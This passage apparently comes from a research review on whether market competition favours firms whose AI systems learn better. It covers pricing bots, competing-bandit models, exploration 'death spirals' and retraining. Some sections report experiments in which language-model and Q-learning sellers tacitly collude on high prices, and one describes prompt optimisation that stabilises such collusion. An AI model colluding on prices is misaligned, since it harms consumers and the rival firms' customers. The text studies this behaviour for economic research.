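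Luo and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prisoner's dilemma. Win-stay, lose-shift gains from updating because a player who always defects can exploit it, whereas tit-for-tat does best without updating. In the pricing game, they found that robust policies with slow update rates tended to beat those with fast rates. The table supports this for the shorter contest, but over 10,000 rounds the fastest rate scored slightly higher against an average opponent. The advantage of slow updating therefore depends on the contest's length and the opponent.

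The researchers also looked for equilibria among these combinations. When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, both used exploitable collusive policies with a learning rate of 0.5 in one equilibrium, and the collusion index reached about 70%. In another, sellers chose that combination about half the time and otherwise used robust policies, mostly with lower learning rates, and the index was around 50%. Collusion can therefore survive even when each seller chooses its policy and learning rate in its own interest.

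The equilibria changed when one seller's unit cost fell to 0.8. The lower-cost seller chose a less collusive policy with the slowest learning rate 91% of the time. The other seller always used the slowest rate, usually with a robust policy. Collusion no longer lasted, because the lower-cost seller had more to gain from undercutting. Calvano and colleagues had found an index of about 76% with an even larger cost difference, but both of their bots used the same algorithm and settings. In Luo and colleagues' unequal market, selection would favour sellers that barely learn during the contest.

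Which rule survives also depends on the other algorithms in the market. The Q-learning bot with a random starting policy did badly against trained Q-learning bots, but when its opponents were trained UCB bots, it was the best reply to most of them and appeared in an equilibrium with a probability of 48%.

### The same test with language models

For language-model sellers, Luo and colleagues replaced the trained policy with a sales history and the learning rate with a line of advice in the prompt. Some sellers had no history, and the others had one from earlier play against a copy of the same model, a robust Q-learning policy or tit-for-tat. In one version, the advice was to choose a strategy that would stay profitable even if the rival learned the best reply to it. The researchers meant this to produce a robust policy that changes slowly. In another version, the advice was to predict the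 rival's strategy and respond to it, which they meant to encourage faster adaptation.

They compared six combinations, all using GPT5-mini, over 50 rounds with four possible prices. Scores are again on the scale of the collusion index.

| Advice in the prompt | Supplied history | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the rival and respond | Against tit-for-tat | 36.8 |
| None | Against a robust Q-learning policy | 25.6 |
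| Stay profitable against the best reply | Against a robust Q-learning policy | 15.1 |
| Predict the rival and respond | Against a copy of itself | 14.5 |
| None | None | 10.8 |
| Stay profitable against the best reply | Against a copy of itself | 10.8 |

Both parts affected the score. Adding the history of play against a robust policy, without any advice, raised it from 10.8 to 25.6. Adding the advice about best replies to that history then lowered it to 15.1. The two highest-scoring combinations were both equilibria with profits close to those under full collusion, but they adapted differently. After a long period of low prices, the first kept trying high prices and gradually restored cooperation with some rivals, while the second quickly fell back to competitive prices when a rival undercut it.

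An owner who copied everything about the best-performing seller would copy both the advice and the history, though only the advice is part of its learning rule. The owner could not tell from its profits alone which of the two had made it perform better. The experiment is also weak evidence about long-term learning, since all the policies stopped changing after about 30 rounds.

### Live learning against retraining

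Selection can favour one live learning rule over another only if live learners can survive alongside frozen agents that developers retrain. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose demand shifts every 100 periods. A live learner loses 5 a period for the 20 periods it takes to adapt, or 100 in all. It also loses 1 a period throughout on exploration, which adds another 100, for a total loss of 200 per shift.

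A frozen agent does not pay for exploration, but after a shift it loses 5 a period until its developer releases a retrained version. If the developer retrains it every $R$ periods and the shift can fall anywhere in that cycle, the average wait is $R/2$ periods, and the average loss is

$$5 \times \frac{R}{2} = 2.5R$$

The frozen agent does better when 2.5$R$ is less than 200, which means $R$ is below 80. This comparison ignores the cost of retraining and the time it takes to collect data. The table shows how the break-even point moves when each assumption changes on its own.

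| Change to the example | When the frozen agent does better |
|---|---|
| None | $R$ below 80 |
| Retraining requires 20 periods of data from after the shift | $R$ below 40 |
| Each retraining costs 20 | $R$ between about 12 and 68 |
| Demand shifts every 1,000 periods | $R$ below 440 |

Rare shifts favour the frozen agent because the live learner keeps paying to explore but seldom discovers anything. A live learner that explored less in quiet periods would reduce this disadvantage. The developer may also have to pay for some exploration, but it can spread the cost across its sellers. If 10 of its 1,000 sellers explore on behalf of the rest, the average cost per seller is 0.01 a period instead of 1.

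Twenty periods is also very fast for a live learner. In the simulations by Bichler and colleagues, even learners that could calculate what every price would have earned needed up to 10,000 periods to settle, and bandit algorithms needed far longer. Those learners started from scratch, so a well-trained bot adjusting to a new level of demand should be much faster. But if it needed more than 100 periods, demand would always shift again before it caught up.

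A frozen language model that reads its sales log counts as a live learner in this calculation, because it can adapt its prices between releases. Such a seller can rely on its log for sudden changes and on new releases for slower ones.

### Variation and inheritance among language-model sellers

Because many sellers can share one model, variation in their learning rules has to come mostly from their setups or their choice of vendor. Setups are easy to vary, and Keppo and colleagues found that just telling sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, usually lowered prices. Setups can also carry over to new markets. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, the optimised prompt gave general strategic guidance instead of specific prices, and sellers that used it priced more steadily in test markets with different demand. But optimisation did not significantly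 change the sellers' total profit. It mainly brought each seller's profit closer to the monopoly level, so owners who judged prompts by total profit would have had little reason to prefer the optimised one.

Vendors' models can behave very differently. *PROVE* (2026) tested ten models for collusion between agents and found collusion rates from 14% to 85%. It also reports that a small adapter, trained on fewer than 200 interactions, cut the rate of another model, Qwen3.6-27B, to 1%. One update by a developer can therefore erase a difference that selection among sellers might take many rounds of copying to produce. However, these rates measure only behaviour, and two models with the same rate could still learn in different ways.

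A learning rule is most simply inherited when an owner copies a setup and keeps the same model, because the new seller then has the whole rule. A rule can also pass from one model to its successor. An updated version of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* reports that GPT-5.2 sellers still charged more than the competitive price in February 2026, about two years after the original experiments with GPT-4. The tendency had lasted through several generations of models. But Luo and colleagues failed to reproduce the finding with GPT5-mini, which suggests that not every model from the same developer shares it. Even where high prices persist, the learning rule behind them may have changed.

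Timing would also limit selection. A contest of 10,000 rounds takes about three months, so if a developer replaces its model every six months, owners can complete only two contests before part of the rule changes. Shorter trials would let owners compare setups more often, but would favour sellers that start with good policies.

Owners who successfully copy a setup may still not know whether they have selected a learning rule or only a policy. Collina and colleagues treat the choice of a prompt as the choice of a fixed policy, so on their account owners who copy prompts are selecting policies. An owner could test this by giving one new seller the successful prompt and log, and another the same prompt with an empty log. Suppose the original seller and the new seller with the full log both earn 300 a round. If the seller with the empty log starts at 220 and climbs to 300 as its log fills, the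 setup contains a learning rule that can reproduce the advantage. If it stays at 220, the advantage depended on the old log. If it earns 300 from the first round, the prompt and model already contained a good policy, and the owner would have to change the market to find out whether the seller can also learn.

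## Whether competition rewards firms whose systems learn better

Even if learning rules differ between firms and persist from one version to the next, the firms that learn best may lose customers before the learning improves their service. A firm that explores gives some of today's customers worse service so that it can serve later ones better. If today's customers leave, the firm also loses the data it needed to improve.

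### Users as customers and as data

*Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017) introduced a model of this problem. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two firms. The chosen firm picks one of several options, such as a list of search results, and only that firm learns how satisfied the user was. Each firm commits to a bandit algorithm before the first user arrives. Users know both algorithms, their own place in the queue and the initial beliefs about the options, but nothing about earlier users' experiences.

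If every user picks the firm with the higher expected satisfaction, each firm does best with a *greedy* algorithm, which always chooses the option that looks best on current evidence. Suppose both firms expect option A to satisfy 60% of users and option B 50%, and one firm plans to try B on its first user. The first user goes to the greedy firm, and so does every later user, because the other firm has still served nobody and still plans to start with B. That firm never finds out whether B is better. Delaying the experiment doesn't help, because a firm that would first explore on its tenth user loses everyone from the tenth arrival onwards.

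The result changes if some users choose at random, because they supply data that no rival can take away. A sufficiently better algorithm then wins all the other users after a learning phase. But Mansour and colleagues proved that a rival can beat almost any such algorithm by copying it and mixing in some greedy choices, so competition here favours a slightly degraded version of the better learner. For example, if 10% of users choose at random, the leading firm serves 95% of users and the other 5%. If the leader uses a copy that makes 10% greedy choices and learns only from the rest, it still learns from about 86 of every 100 users, while the firm with the original learns from 5.

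If a small difference in quality moves only a few users, better algorithms win under much weaker conditions, but both firms typically end up with about half the market. Selection for better learning would be more dependable in such a market, but slow.

### Market shares of greedy and exploring firms

In *The Perils of Exploration under Competition*, Aridor, Liu and colleagues (2019) simulated users who judge each firm only by its reputation, which is the average satisfaction of its last 100 users. Users choose the firm with the higher score, however small the gap. The firms could use a greedy algorithm, an *epsilon-greedy* one that picks an option at random 5% of the time, or Thompson sampling, which directs its experiments towards promising options. Without competition, Thompson sampling does best in the long run and the greedy algorithm does worst.

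The table shows the average share that a firm using Thompson sampling won against a greedy firm, as reported in *Competing Bandits*, the updated account by Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020). The researchers simulated 1,000 versions of three kinds of market. Each contest had ten options and 2,000 users, and each firm served some warm-up users before competing.

| Satisfaction rates of the ten options | 20 warm-up users | 250 warm-up users | 500 warm-up users |
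|---|---|---|---|
| Often very high or very low | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Spread evenly from 25% to 75% | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One at 70%, the rest at 50% | 68% | 62% | 65% |

With a short warm-up, both firms choose the greedy algorithm in the first two kinds of market. In the first, greedy won 63% of users against epsilon-greedy. In the second, the two algorithms tied, and the researchers assumed that firms prefer the simpler algorithm in a tie. Thompson sampling won in the third kind of market, where no option is very bad, so exploring does little harm.

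A firm can lose the whole market in a few steps. Suppose the greedy firm satisfied 15 of its 20 warm-up users and the exploring firm only 11, because it was still testing weak options. Their reputations are 75% and 55%, so the next user goes to the greedy firm. The exploring firm gets no new data, so its reputation stays at 55%. The greedy firm would have to disappoint its next eight users in a row to fall below 55%. If its favourite option satisfies 80% of users, the chance of this is about three in a million. The exploring firm may be close to identifying an option that satisfies 95%, but it has no users to test it on.

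Aridor and colleagues call this a "death spiral", and it was often immediate. When a firm using Thompson sampling competed with a greedy firm in the first kind of market after 20 warm-up users, every user chose the same firm in at least half of the runs.

When users choose by reputation, a firm also benefits from being ahead often, regardless of the margin. A greedy algorithm tends either to find a good option early and do slightly better than an explorer, or to get stuck on a bad one and do much worse. If it led by 2 points in six markets out of ten and trailed by 20 points in the other four, it could win more users despite providing worse service on average. In the first kind of market, the greedy firm kept 56% of users against epsilon-greedy even after 500 warm-up users.

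### Early entrants and undecided users

A firm that enters early can explore while its users have no alternative. Aridor and colleagues gave one firm 200 extra users before its rival arrived, and when the head start was long enough, Thompson sampling became that firm's best choice in all three kinds of market. They then removed either the extra data or reputation to see which mattered more. The table shows the market share a greedy entrant won in the first kind of market.

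| What the early firm gained from its head start | Against Thompson sampling | Against a greedy firm |
|---|---|---|
| No head start | 69% | 50% |
| Reputation only | 34% | 33% |
| Data only | 15% | 33% |
| Reputation and data | 12% | 30% |

Data alone helped the firm with the better learning algorithm far more than it helped the greedy firm, so an early firm has reason to adopt a better algorithm. A late entrant's best choice in this market is still the greedy algorithm. With the better algorithm, it would attract few users to learn from. When both firms used Thompson sampling, the entrant won less than 1% of users.

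Random users have a similar effect, but it takes time. When 10% of users chose at random, Thompson sampling's share against a greedy firm was 43% after 2,000 users, so an investor comparing their shares at that point would have backed the worse learner. Thompson sampling's share rose to 66% after 5,000 users and 76% after 10,000. Without random users, it stayed at about 30%.

### Shared data and users who plan ahead

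The penalty for exploring also depends on how far ahead users look. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies users who choose one of two platforms and stay for the whole learning period. These users care about their total satisfaction, possibly with less weight on later rounds, so they may accept early experiments that lead to better service. With only one user, competition gives that user the best service any available algorithm could provide.

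When there are many users and platforms don't share data, a large user base can make up for a worse algorithm. Suppose an established platform has 1,000 users and gives each a value of 80. An entrant's algorithm would give each user 85 if it had 1,000 users, but only 60 if it had one. No user gains by switching alone, so the entrant attracts nobody. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that competition can settle at any level of service between the best a platform could offer a lone user and the best it could offer if everyone joined it. A platform that enters early can hold the market with service at the bottom of this range.

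Sharing all data removes the advantage of a large user base, but each user would like to benefit from experiments on other people. A platform that explores as much as users collectively need can therefore lose them to one that explores less. In one example with a safe option and a risky one, service with shared data was better than the worst outcome with separate data but worse than the best. Firms may also refuse to share. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (2026) points out that giving data to a rival improves the rival's model and can help it take market share.

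### Firms that retrain against each other

Recent work replaces bandit algorithms with firms that retrain predictive models. In Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, each user chooses at random among the firms whose models are right about that user. With two firms, a firm's market share is

$$\text{share} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{accuracy} + \text{share of users whom only this firm gets right})$$

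Suppose a rival is right about 75 of every 100 users. A model that is right about 70 of those 75 and 10 of the other 25 is 80% accurate and wins 45% of the market. A model that is right about 45 of the 75 and all of the other 25 is only 70% accurate but wins 47.5%, so selection by market share would favour the less accurate model.

The order of retraining also mattered. In experiments with two firms, the one that updated last usually won more users, with a median lead of 4.8 percentage points. With three to six firms, the one that updated first had the advantage, because it could claim a group of users and leave the others to compete for the rest. These experiments don't include the feedback between users and data, since all the firms trained on the same data. They are good evidence that the timing of updates can affect market share, but they don't show that retraining more often is better.

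*Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) models the feedback from users' choices to firms' learning. In the model, firms learn only from the users who choose them, and some users prefer a particular firm whatever its quality. A firm can then become very good for its regular users and very bad for everyone else, without ever getting the data that would correct this. It can still keep its regular users, so competition may not penalize its narrow learning.

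Narang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a firm queries its rivals' models and trains on the answers. In a task that involved predicting people's employment from census data, this raised one firm's accuracy across the whole population from about 60% to 78%. In a further test, 50 queries were enough to reach about 78%. The main experiments assumed that the firm knew which rival each user preferred, although the method still helped when some queries went to the wrong rival. Such copying could weaken selection on update procedures, because a firm can acquire what a rival has learned without adopting the rival's way of learning.

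How much a data advantage grows depends partly on the update procedure. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) describes a market in which better models attract more use, which produces more training data, while old data loses value as users' requests change. If this feedback is strong enough, one firm takes the whole market, but several can coexist if it is weaker. The feedback depends partly on how efficiently a firm turns its logs into useful training data, and competition could select for that efficiency. But having more users can outweigh being less efficient. A firm with three times its rival's users and half its efficiency would still collect 50% more useful data.

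Direct evidence on retraining frequency is sparse. *ML-Based Bidding Price Prediction for Pay-As-Bid Ancillary Services Markets* (2025) compared weekly and monthly retraining for bids in the German market for reserve power. Revenue barely changed, and some models earned slightly less with retraining. The new data could add little to the original training set, so the result may not hold in markets that change quickly. The result fits the earlier break-even calculation, in which frequent retraining is worth little when demand seldom shifts.

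### Exploration away from customers

A firm that retrains offline can avoid much of the reputation penalty by exploring in simulation. This works like a longer warm-up, which raised Thompson sampling's share from 31% to 75% in the first kind of market. The comparison holds only if the simulated customers behave like real ones.

Exploring on a small share of traffic helps less reliably. If the best option satisfies 90% of users and a random one satisfies 50%, exploring on 5% of users lowers average satisfaction by 2 percentage points. The simulated users always chose the higher score, so even a small loss could send all of them to the rival, though most real customers would probably not notice it. A firm with a million users a day could explore on one in a thousand, collecting 1,000 results a day and lowering average satisfaction by only 0.04 points. At the same rate, an entrant with 1,000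 users a day would collect one result, so this approach mostly helps firms that are already large.

Exploration can even increase revenue. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) studied an advertising platform in Asia that has to learn which advertisements users will click. The platform's revenue was highest with much more exploration than the learning problem alone would justify. Because the study covers auctions on a single platform, it shows that exploration need not reduce revenue, but it doesn't show that exploration wins users from a competitor.

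### Prices and rivals that respond

The models of Mansour, Aridor and Jagadeesan have no prices, and their firms don't change their algorithms in response to each other. Aridor and colleagues suggest that a firm that could set prices might keep its early users by charging them less while it explores. A firm could also stop exploring if its market share collapsed. Either response would make the death spiral less likely than it is in the simulations.

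Price competition creates a different difficulty because a rival's response changes what an experiment seems to show. In the logit market with 1,000 shoppers, two sellers that charge 1.70 earn 304 each. If one tries 1.80 and its rival stays at 1.70, the first seller earns 272 and will probably conclude that the increase was a mistake. If the rival also moves to 1.80, the first seller earns 327 and may conclude the opposite. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) describes software that monitors competitors' websites and updates a seller's price when they change theirs, so a rival using it might follow before the experiment ends.

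Better learning may not raise profit in a market where pricing bots compete, even if what the bots learn is accurate. In Asker and colleagues' simulations, the bots that learned most from each sale drove prices down to the competitive level. The bandit results on users and reputation therefore apply more directly to search engines, recommendation services and AI assistants than to pricing bots.

### Measuring selection on update procedures

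Usage data show that customers switch between model versions. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Use of each new model jumped and then levelled off within a few weeks. However, a new Claude model seemed to draw users mainly from older Claude models, which would not increase the developer's share.

Large leads on this marketplace have also been temporary. According to *State of AI* (2026), two DeepSeek models made up more than half of open-model use in late 2024, but later no open model had more than 25%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models handled about 80% of all OpenRouter traffic in mid-2025, while those from the four leading US laboratories handled only 23% by July 2026. These shifts are evidence against a data advantage strong enough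 to lock in a leader, at least where switching is easy. They don't show that the winners had better update procedures, because open models were also much cheaper.

Some customers keep old versions after better ones appear. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) suggests a version that has passed a customer's own tests can remain a safe default. It proposes measuring this properly by following usage from each release date, tracking when groups of customers switch versions, and estimating how long each version stays in use.

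To detect selection on update procedures, researchers would also need to record how each developer trains and approves new versions, how much each release improves, and how much it costs to use. They could then compare developers whose current models are similar in quality and price but whose update procedures differ. If one procedure keeps producing larger improvements and its developer gains customers over several releases, the procedure has an advantage beyond that of any single version. If rivals then adopt the procedure and gain customers too, it is spreading. Cursor's modest gains in split tests show only that new versions worked better for existing users.

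An experiment could separate the effect of the procedure from the developer's other strengths. A vendor could start 400 business customers on the same model, update half of the copies daily and the other half monthly, and compare renewals after a year. It would have to keep prices and support the same for both groups. If 170 of the 200 customers with daily updates renewed and only 140 of the others did, the schedule would probably have affected which version of the service survived.

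The RealPage settlement bars the company from training its software on confidential data less than a year old, which may offer a natural experiment. If other vendors can still train on newer data, researchers could check whether RealPage's forecasts become less accurate and whether landlords leave. But the settlement also restricts the data RealPage's software can use while running, and landlords may leave because of the lawsuit. Researchers would need to measure forecast accuracy separately from customer losses to tell whether the training restriction was responsible.
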